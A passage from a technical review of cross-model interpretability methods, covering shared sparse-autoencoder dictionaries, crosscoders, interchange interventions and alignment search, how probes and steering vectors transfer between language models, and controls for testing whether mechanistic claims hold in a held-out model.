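To test whether labels transfer between models, Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents from the texts that activate them most, then scored how clearly each description identifies its latent in each model. About one in six descriptions reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model, and these averaged 0.85 across all four, so clear labels mostly transfer. Most latents have no clear automatic label, but this is no worse than for separate SAEs.

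In another test, the researchers labeled each latent separately for each of the four models, using only that model's most activating texts. For 88 of 90 latents, all four labels named the same concept, and for the other two latents, the labels agreed in part. The 90 latents came from a pool that the researchers had built mostly by picking latents with broad use and high correlations between models. The most activating texts of such latents are largely the same in every model, so the labels should agree. The result shows that one label is enough for well-aligned latents, but not what share of the dictionary is well aligned.

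A label describes when a latent is active, but the latent's effect on the model's output may be different. Ognev's group gave each latent an input score for how well it detects something in the text and an output score for how well amplifying it produces related text. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. A latent's output score in one model therefore predicts less than a quarter of the variation in output scores in another.

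They also added each of 280 latents to the activations of every model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted words like "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

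Finally, they steered each model with 12 labelled latents, each at multiples of its natural strength. A panel of language models judged whether the concept appeared and rated the text's coherence from 1 to 5. The coherence figures leave out Gemma, which scored poorly even without steering.

| Strength | Increase in share of texts with the concept | Coherence | Coherence without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
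| 1 | 0.16 to 0.22 | 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.42 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 3.8 to 4.3 |
| 4 | about 0.5 | fluency collapses | 3.8 to 4.3 |

Steering with random latents at the same strength changed the share by at most 0.04, so the effect is specific to the chosen latents. Latents for broad topics, such as geology or war reporting, steered most of the models, but latents that detect particular tokens, such as month names, steered none. Researchers can therefore use one shared latent to steer several models, but they need to test its effect in each one. None of these tests replaced part of one model's activation with part of another's, as an interchange intervention would.

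### Deciding that a model lacks a feature

A shared dictionary should also reveal features that only one model has. The simplest sign of such a feature is a latent that fires in one model and not in the others. Thasarathan's group found such latents for DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines, uphill slopes and tilted views. They attribute these to DINOv2's training, which compares different crops of the same image.

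However, firing depends on a cutoff, so a latent that ranks just below the top k counts as silent. Whether a latent appears to be shared also depends on how much text the researchers examine. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 of SharedSAE's latents appeared to fire for only one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, while 497 were shared and the rest fired too rarely to classify. From the single-model latents on the larger sample, Ognev and colleagues then took the 66 with the least evidence of agreement and examined the encoders' raw responses, without the top-k cutoff. Another 41 proved to be shared. Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, clearly responded in just one model, 21 of them in Gemma.

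This small number is weak evidence of how much the models differ, because the cross-reconstruction loss discourages latents that describe only one model. A model's peculiarities may be in the part of its activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Crosscoders use the length of a latent's direction in each decoder. If d_A and d_B are a latent's directions in models A and B, the relative norm is

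‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 1 suggests that only model A uses the latent. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways that conclusions based on these lengths can be wrong. The original crosscoder keeps codes sparse with a penalty rather than a TopK rule. For each latent, the penalty is its strength multiplied by the sum of its two lengths.

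The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. For a latent of strength 1 that should contribute an amount s to a model, training the crosscoder sets the length d to minimise (s − d)² + λd, where λ sets the size of the penalty. This gives d = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a latent that contributes 2 to a chat model and 0.4 to its base model gets lengths of 1.5 and 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

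The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two latents, one for each model, that fire on the same texts. Each latent then looks exclusive to one model. Training doesn't discourage this split, because the penalty adds up lengths, so two one-sided latents add the same penalty as one shared latent.

Minder and colleagues check for this by measuring how much of a latent's chat-model direction best explains the base model's activations, then dividing by the same measure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this check. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of texts largely avoided both problems, because it doesn't penalize length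 and because splitting a concept into two latents uses up two of the limited places.

The check relies on the chat model having inherited the base model's coordinates, which separately trained models do not share. For such pairs, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reserves part of the dictionary for each model, 5% in the main experiments, and a latent reserved for one model cannot be used to reconstruct the other's activations. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared latents because those reduce the error for both models. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama in an ordinary crosscoder had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean exclusive to Llama.

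In a reserved latent, the other model's length is exactly zero only because the design forces it to be. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the approach on artificial data with known concepts. It recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tend to fire often and for several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

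For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken use a separately fitted linear map to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other, then steer both models and have a language model compare the outputs. If the effects differ completely, the latent gets the top score for exclusivity. More reserved latents reached that score than ordinary latents that were one-sided. This check can also fail, because a linear map may translate a direction badly when activations vary little along it, even if the other model has the concept.

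Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen latent for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with each latent changed its own model's answers in the expected direction and had almost no effect on the other model. Across five training runs that varied the random start or the reserved share, the Qwen latent appeared every time and the Llama latent four times. Narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three runs. Most latents marked as exclusive correspond to no meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates for testing. They also stress that a direction found in only one model can represent a concept that both models have, so Llama may encode the party's positions without having a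 comparable direction for them.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) learn during training how much of the dictionary to share. A fixed random projection maps each image model's activations to the same width, and a single encoder serves all the models. Each latent j has a learned gate gⱼ between 0 and 1. A fraction gⱼ of the latent's strength goes to a decoder shared by all models, and the rest goes to a model-specific decoder. In this design, a shared latent has both the same index and the same direction for every model.

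For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the two parts together explained 60% of the variance and the common decoder alone explained 54%, compared with 71% for separate SAEs. But a latent that fires for only one model can still have a gate near 1 and end up in the shared part, because the gate has one value for all models and a loss term rewards the common decoder for reconstructing as much as possible. Retrieval results suggest that this happens. With ConvNeXt added as a fourth model, the common decoder again explained about 54% of the variance. However, its output for an image in one model retrieved the same image in another only 3% of the time among 5,000 candidates. Chance would give 0.02%, but the rate should be much higher than 3% if most of the shared part described images in the same way across models.

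A gate near 0 is no clearer. It sends the latent to every model's private decoder at once, so it does not identify the model that lacks the feature. The division also depends on the weight given to the loss term that pushes gates towards 0 or 1. Zhu and Luo found that too much weight makes the gates close early and ruins the alignment, and they know of no principled way to choose the weight.

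## Whether shared coordinates have the same effect in each model

Retrieval accuracy, FVE and probes only provide evidence about whether a coordinate of a shared space carries the same information in several models, not whether changing it has the same effect in each. Steering tests with SharedSAE gave some reason to doubt that shared information implies a shared effect, since a latent's effect in one model only loosely predicted its effect in another.

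### Information that a model never uses

Suppose two models judge whether a product review is positive. Each review has a tone and a star rating, which usually agree. For each review, both models have the same activation, with one coordinate for tone and one for the rating. But model A's output depends only on the tone, and model B's only on the rating.

| Activation (tone, rating) | Model A | Model B |
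|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | positive | positive |
| (−1, −1) | negative | negative |
| (1, 1), tone changed to −1 | negative | positive |
| (1, 1), rating changed to −1 | positive | negative |

The two models match perfectly on any geometric measure, and a probe for tone is equally accurate in both. But changing the tone coordinate reverses model A's verdict and has no effect on model B's, because model B never uses that coordinate.

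Such gaps also occur in real systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes one in human vision: researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes decode the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer changes the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changes the answer even though probes recover little about the count.

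*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a linear method can recover a term's broader category from the activations of four language models, and whether the same directions control which word each model predicts. Accuracy at recovering the category was roughly 0.5 to 0.9 across all four models. The control score was mostly between 0.35 and 0.7, but it was often low in Qwen3 14B even where accuracy was reasonable. A shared space could therefore hold the same category information for all four models, but editing that information could have little effect in Qwen3 14B.

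*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar case in Gemma. A linear probe can detect from the activations whether a past gain or loss has been realized or exists only on paper, but steering along the probe's direction does not reliably change how much risk the model takes. This alone doesn't prove that Gemma doesn't use the information, because the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it.

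### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention tests effects directly. A researcher runs the model on one text, the source, and saves part of an activation. The researcher then runs the model on another text, the target, and replaces the same part of its activation with the saved one. If that part encodes the tone of a review, the model should treat the target as having the source's tone.

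The right part is hard to find and is rarely a set of individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two neurons that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20°, so each neuron mixes the two, and the network outputs "true" if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8.

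For the target (0, 1), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94. For the source (1, 1), they have 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first neuron's value from the source to the target gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". It would change to "true" if the first neuron stood for the first input. Rotating the values back by 20° before the swap makes the first coordinate equal the first input. Swapping that coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

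Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. If t and s are the target's and source's activations, the activation after the swap is

h′ = [tQ(I − D) + sQD]Qᵀ,

where Q is the rotation and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement. Training then adjusts Q until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The share of swaps that match is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

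Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network that receives two pairs of objects and classifies whether both pairs have the same relation (equal or unequal). Swapping the two equality relations gave an IIA of up to 100% in the first layer, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These figures are from the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used in training.

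The group also ran two checks that matter for larger models. In the first, on untrained networks that answered at chance, DAS could not raise the IIA when the network was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A high IIA can therefore come from random structure if DAS has enough dimensions to search. In the second, DAS found a variable in a BERT language model for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", with an IIA of 100%. A further search split this variable almost perfectly into two parts that just identified the two words, so even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what the swapped part represents.

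### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to swaps between models. Each model i has its own matrix Qᵢ, a rotation with one overall scale factor, that leads into common coordinates. The first few of these form the shared behavioural subspace, which should hold everything that affects the output. The remaining coordinates hold whatever is irrelevant to it. A swap from model A into model B gives

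h′ = [tQ_B(I − D) + sQ_A D]Q_B⁻¹.

Model B should then continue as model A would have continued from the source. Training averages the error over all ordered pairs of models, including each model paired with itself. Swaps within a single model encourage the fit to find a subspace that excludes information the model doesn't use. Grant reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the worst direction of transfer, so a high score requires success in every direction.

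In the review example, Model Alignment Search could reach 100% IIA by matching model A's tone coordinate with model B's rating coordinate, since each determines its model's verdict. GPA would match tone with tone, as long as tone and rating disagree in some reviews. So the best space for comparing information can differ from the best space for comparing effects. A high IIA also doesn't show what evidence each model used to reach its verdict.

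Grant mostly tested the method on small networks that handle numbers. In the basic task, a network receives 1 to 20 symbols and then must produce the same number of responses. The recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from token to token, had 128-dimensional activations, but swapping as few as 4 dimensions was enough to transfer the behaviour. Swaps between two such networks worked about as well as DAS within a single network.

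Swaps between a recurrent network and a two-layer transformer mostly failed, even though their hidden states scored as similar on standard measures. The transformer recomputes the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so replacing a single activation doesn't reset the count.

The method can also test one variable at a time. Some recurrent networks were trained to give the count modulo 4 or rounded to a multiple of 3. Swaps within each network could control its count, but the counts were less interchangeable between networks trained on different tasks. In networks trained on arithmetic, the number of remaining operations was interchangeable with the count in the basic task. The running total was less interchangeable with that count, even when Grant used only totals from 1 to 10 to match the range of the number of remaining operations.

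In a more practical test, Grant fine-tuned six copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, three on toxic text and three on non-toxic text. The fit used 10,000 swaps per pair of models, each covering all tokens up to a sampled position. The score, IIA, was how often the receiving model predicted the source model's next tokens. Toxic models had a higher IIA with one another than with non-toxic models. Grant found no such significant difference for the non-toxic models.

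This is at most a proof of principle for detecting toxicity. All six models started from the same weights, which makes them easier to align than separately trained ones. After each swap, the receiving model also continued from the source's text, so it could have predicted some tokens without the swap. If toxic models write more repetitive text, that alone might raise their score. A baseline without swaps would measure this effect.

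The formulas allow any number of models, but all of Grant's experiments compare two at a time. Grant notes that adding models could make the alignment worse or help isolate what all the models use. These results don't show whether one behavioural subspace would work for ten language models.

### Why stitching can succeed between different models

Grant also stitched the counting networks together, and a map of rank 2 gave nearly perfect accuracy, whereas swaps needed 4 dimensions. Stitching is easier because it replaces the whole activation. The map only has to produce one acceptable activation for each output and need not reproduce the receiving model's other variation. It can also draw on information that the source model never uses. In the review example, a map from model A to model B can pass on the rating. The combined model then performs as well as model B, even though models A and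 B rely on different evidence.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models trained on different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. They also succeeded with clustered random noise in place of a model. Presumably the noise works because its clusters are already separate, so the map only has to send each cluster to an activation that the upper layers classify correctly.

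*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to not checking whether both models are insensitive to the same changes in the input. It argues that training the map on final outputs can be too loose, while matching activations directly can be too strict, because later layers may be unaffected by some of the differences. Its compromise is to train the map so that the stitched model reproduces the receiving model's activations in every layer from the stitching point to the second-to-last.

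Representations can also align closely without having a usable effect. In the Pythia experiment of Zhang and Xin, the larger model answered 8.8% of the questions correctly with its own activations and 0.25% when translated activations replaced them. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the originals, but correcting the length raised accuracy only to 0.76%. Putting the model's own activations back in the same way left accuracy at 8.8%, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop. With such a low baseline, the experiment reveals little about reasoning, but the drop is clear. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.97, a translated vector of the same length as the original activation has an error about a quarter of that length.

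*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models. Retrieval matched translated activations to their counterparts well above chance for all three pairs of text-generating models, but the activations affected the generated text in only one pair. Mistral-7B had some of the best retrieval results but showed no measurable effect. Translation through the Universal Activation Bus did better, but the test replaced only the activation at the last token.

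### How probes and steering vectors move between models

A probe and a steering vector each have one number per coordinate of the activation, but transferring them to another model requires different maps. Suppose a researcher fits one map from model A to model B and another back, so that h_B ≈ h_A M + b and h_A ≈ h_B N + c. Because the maps are fitted by regression, N is generally not the inverse of M.

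A steering vector v is a change in the activation. If model A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + v, its translation moves by

(h_A + v)M + b − (h_A M + b) = vM.

Steering vectors therefore move by the forward map. A probe w gives each activation a score, h_A wᵀ. To apply it in model B, one has to express model A's activation in terms of model B's:

h_A wᵀ ≈ (h_B N + c)wᵀ = h_B(wNᵀ)ᵀ + cwᵀ.

The new probe is wNᵀ, so transferring a probe means multiplying it by the transpose of the reverse map N. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't change their order.

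In a GPA space, the forward map is a rotation R and the reverse map is Rᵀ. A probe w therefore becomes w(Rᵀ)ᵀ = wR, which is the same rule as for steering vectors. In a shared space with separate linear encoders E and decoders D, a steering vector u becomes uD in the model, while a probe w becomes wEᵀ.

Moving a probe between models by the rule for steering vectors can change how it ranks texts. Suppose model B has the same activations as model A, except that the first coordinate is twice as large. In model A, the probe (1, 1) gives texts with activations (3, 4) and (5, 1) scores of 7 and 6. In model B, the same texts have activations (6, 4) and (10, 1), and the correct probe, (0.5, 1), gives them the same scores. The steering-vector rule instead turns the probe into (2, 1), which gives scores of 16 and 21 and reverses the order.

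### Which transfers better

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used both rules to ask whether models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all tuned to follow instructions.

They first compared the two roles within each model. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers, and Σ the covariance of activations within the classes. They tested directions of the form

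Δ(Σ + λI)⁻¹,

rescaled to length 1. For large λ, this is nearly the mean difference Δ. A smaller λ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, which helps a probe to separate the classes. To compare steering fairly, they chose strengths that changed next-token predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe steered 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. Gemma's mean difference is a poor probe for truthfulness (AUROC 0.60), but steering with it changes the model's preference between true and false answers.

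For transfer, Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps in both directions on 12,800 neutral texts. They scored each transferred probe by the ratio of its AUROC to that of the receiving model's own probe, after subtracting 0.5 for chance from each. For steering, they used the ratio of the transferred mean difference's effect to that of the receiving model's own. They tested two concepts on six directed pairs of models, for twelve cases in all. As controls, they tried the wrong rule for each role and transferred probes with a rotation.

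| Moved | Map | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Transposed reverse map | 81 to 91% | 86 to 91% |
| Probe | Forward map (wrong rule) | 10 to 87% | −10 to 86% |
| Probe | Rotation | 80 to 93% | 57 to 95% |
| Steering vector | Forward map | 44 to 69% | 65 to 93% |
| Steering vector | Transposed reverse map (wrong rule) | −13 to 61% | 5 to 85% |

The controls confirm that the rule matters, especially for Gemma, where probes moved by the wrong rule kept at most 17% of the receiving model's above-chance performance. With the right rules, steering kept less than probing did in 11 of the 12 cases, the exception being sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

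This result is less clear by the stricter criteria the researchers had set in advance. They counted a role as strongly shared if it kept at least 80%, and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. Nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. Two cases counted as shared in both roles, and one as shared only for probing.

The comparison also favours probes because their AUROCs are close to the maximum, where a probe can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation, and by this measure their advantage over steering held in 9 of 12 cases. The maps may also account for part of the loss in steering, since they explained only 13 to 47% of the variance on texts about the two concepts, compared with 48 to 70% on neutral text. Refitting the maps on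 texts closer to the concepts would test this.

The twelve cases come from only three models, so they are far from independent. A third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer, showed the same tendency in all six directed pairs. The figures were 89 to 96% for probes and 30 to 79% for steering. Sadeghi and Becker reasonably treat the difference as a tendency in these models rather than a general law.

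A low cosine similarity, like the one Kim and Han found for Gemma's factual-question direction, is weak evidence that a transferred direction will have no effect. When sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen were moved to Gemma, their cosines with Gemma's own mean difference were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than with shuffled labels. Steering with these vectors still had 72% and 70% of the effect of steering with Gemma's own vector. Much of Gemma's mean difference evidently lies in directions that have little to do with sentiment.

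### States that a model never reaches by itself

Testing effects by intervention can create activations that no text produces. In the review example, if tone and rating always agreed, changing only the tone would give (−1, 1), a combination that never occurs. The model's response to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions often produce activations outside the range that occurs naturally. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that for any convex region except a box with sides parallel to the axes, some swaps of coordinates between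 points in the region produce a point outside it.

Grant and colleagues then measured the problem for three methods: adding a mean difference, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS to study the language model Alpaca. Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

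The difference is often harmless, for instance when it lies in directions that don't affect the later layers. To show how it can mislead, they built a network that assigns an input to class A if the total output of three units is above zero, and to class B otherwise. They then added the mean difference between the classes to the two class B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
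| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both inputs now count as class A, but for the first input the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The intervention therefore only appears to confirm that the mean difference controls the decision. Such an effect may also appear only when the context changes. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the example, the same intervention gave class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

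Swaps between models are probably more likely to produce unnatural activations, because translation adds its own error. The short vectors in Zhang and Xin's experiment are an extreme case. An unnatural activation can make a transfer fail even when both models use the information in the same way. It can also make a transfer appear to succeed through a pathway that neither model normally uses.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a loss that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the combination of values the swap should produce. If h* is this average and h′ the activation after the swap, the loss is

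½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½cos(h′, h*).

Grant had introduced it in *Model Alignment Search* for comparisons with a network that researchers can record from but not alter, such as a brain.

One experiment used artificial data with two known features and replaced the usual loss on outputs with a version of this loss limited to the swapped features. The change reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting rotations also worked better on groups of classes they had not been fitted to. In the Boundless DAS experiment, adding a small amount of the original loss reduced the distance without lowering the IIA.

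Staying closer to natural activations reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it, so Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in different contexts. The loss needs natural examples with the right combination of values, which were rare in the dataset for the Boundless DAS experiment. In the review example where tone and rating always agree, there would be no such examples to average.

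## Testing whether a mechanistic claim survives a change of model

A mechanistic claim explains a model's behavior by what happens inside the model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require such an explanation to state both an algorithm and where in the network it runs. Many published claims state only that a direction in the activations represents a concept. Before testing a claim in a second model, a researcher has to decide which part of it should also hold there.

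The table lists five claims about how a model might judge film reviews. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

| Claim about one model | What must recur in another | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction separates positive from negative reviews | The direction, once translated | A probe carried through a shared space |
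| Moving along that direction changes the verdict | Its effect on the output | Steering or an interchange intervention |
| The direction appears halfway up the network | Its relative depth | A separate shared space at each depth |
| Certain attention heads produce it | The components and their connections | A search for the circuit in each model |
| The model adds up positive and negative words | The steps of the computation | Interventions on each step, in each model |

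### Strong and weak universality

The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes strong universality as the hypothesis that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. Weak universality requires only that networks follow the same general principles.

So far the evidence favours the weak form. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as two rearrangements of a list. The networks all used a variant of one algorithm, but those with the same architecture sometimes relied on different internal representations, or learned the same ones in a different order. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks with different circuits can share an algorithm at the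 level of the whole network. So a claim about an algorithm can hold in a new model even when the matching claim about a circuit does not.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which two models' mechanisms might correspond. Components can do the same job (functional), sit at a similar depth (positional), emerge at a similar point in training (developmental), interact with other components in similar ways (relational), or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space (configurational). Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum standard for calling two circuits the same, and agreement on the other axes a reason for more confidence.

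To test the framework, Trott looked for attention heads that mostly attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each with a different random seed. Such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all four sizes. Their development over training correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any curves that start flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, but here the rises also came at nearly the same time.

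The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. So the claim that a head of this kind forms after about two billion tokens generalizes better than the claim that it sits in layer 3, even between models that differ only in their random seed. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to predictions, so whether they serve the same function across models remains open.

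### What one layer's activations leave out

Researchers can use a shared space to test claims about directions and their effects, but not to identify the heads or circuits behind them. The space receives only activations, and each activation is the sum of what all the components below it have added.

Suppose two models reach a value of 6 along the sentiment direction halfway through the network. In the first, one attention head adds 5 and the other components add 1 in total. In the second, six components add 1 each. Both models have the same coordinates in the shared space and could pass the same probing and steering tests, although their circuits have little in common.

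To test a claim about depth, a researcher could build a separate shared space at each quarter of the models' depth and see where a transferred probe starts to work. Picking the best layer in each model beforehand would defeat the purpose, because that choice already allows the depth to differ between models.

### The test in order

The following order keeps information about the held-out model from influencing the prediction:

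1. Fix the claim, the kinds of text it covers, the rule for choosing layers, the measures and the threshold for success.
2. Build the shared space from the source models on neutral text, without labels for the concept, and freeze it.
3. Use labelled texts in the source models to find a probe and a steering direction in shared coordinates. These are the prediction.
4. Attach the held-out model with a map fitted on neutral text.
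5. Apply the probe, unchanged, to the held-out model's activations.
6. Carry the steering direction into the held-out model and measure how its output changes. Unless the maps are rotations, probes and steering directions need different transfer rules.
7. Only then use labelled texts to find the held-out model's own direction, and compare the results.

A mechanistic claim has to specify which texts it covers because one task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided four tasks into 32 variants and found that a circuit from one variant often fails on another variant of the same task, within the same model. If a claim about sentiment is based on film reviews but tested on sarcastic posts, the claim may fail for reasons unrelated to the change of model. Wu and Khosla also stress that both the measure and the inputs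 affect whether models appear to converge.

The threshold should be an effect size, because statistical significance is too easy to reach. When Gabriel and colleagues compared distances between texts in five models, agreement was significant at every depth, even in the middle layers, where the correlation was only 0.33 to 0.45.

Neutral text matters because a map fitted on texts that contain the concept is likely to align that concept between the models. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, transferred a direction for harmful requests between models with very different architectures. They used a rotation because a more flexible map could construct the target model's own direction, making the models look alike even if they were not. But a rotation can also turn any single direction into any other, and they fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts,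 the same contrast they were testing. They also held out the hardest category of prompts, on which the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.75 and the target's own probe 0.78. This is better evidence, although the fit still included other harmful prompts.

### Controls

The most important control for steering is a random direction of the same length. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned small models from four families on insecure code, and the models then often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own direction for this change reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random and orthogonal directions had almost no effect in three of the models, but the result for Gemma was borderline.

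Directions translated from another family by a ridge map also reduced the number of such answers in six of twelve directed pairs, by 13 to 46. However, random or orthogonal directions of the same length reduced it about as much, so these reductions are not evidence that the models share a direction. This may be because the translated vectors were longer, since a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a behaviour. Syed's rule requires every control to have less than half the effect of the direction under test.

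Neurons can outperform random controls without carrying the information they seem to carry. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result held on new questions. But giving the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing. They apparently supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and there is no sign that this signal carries information about a particular country. A comparable control in a shared space is to transfer the direction of an unrelated concept in the same way.

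Another control is to rebuild the space after shuffling which texts belong together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compared how 23 language models arrange the directions that promote 1,456 different words. The similarity score was 0.78 in late layers and 0.002 with shuffled words. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the AUROC of their transferred probe fell from 1.00 to 0.33. Such drops show that the fitting procedure doesn't produce the match by itself. But models that share only broad topics would also pass this control, so shuffling texts within each topic is stricter.

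Testing a claim on untrained models shows how much of the result comes from the map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. They demonstrated this with indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although they cannot do the task. This is a reason to prefer rotations or linear maps when testing a claim. Comparison with an untrained model is especially necessary for shared spaces that use neural-network adapters.

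The last control is a direct map from one source model to the held-out model. If the direct map succeeds but the shared space fails, the problem is probably in the shared space.

### A hypothetical test of sentiment

Suppose a researcher has found a sentiment direction in five source models and wants to test it in a sixth, model W. All numbers in this example are hypothetical.

The claim is that one direction halfway up the network separates positive from negative film reviews, and that steering along it changes whether the model says the reviewer liked the film. The researcher sets three conditions in advance. The transferred probe must keep at least 80% of the above-chance AUROC of W's own probe. Steering with the transferred direction must have at least half the effect of steering with W's own direction, and each steering control must have less than half the effect of the transferred direction.

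| Test in model W (hypothetical) | AUROC | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| W's own direction | 0.95 | 40 points |
| Sentiment through the shared space | 0.89 | 26 points |
| Sentiment through a direct map | 0.87 | 24 points |
| Random direction of the same length | 0.51 | 4 points |
| Sentiment through a space fitted on shuffled pairs | 0.53 | 5 points |
| Formality through the shared space | 0.55 | 6 points |
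| Sentiment through the shared space, in an untrained copy of W | 0.66 | – |

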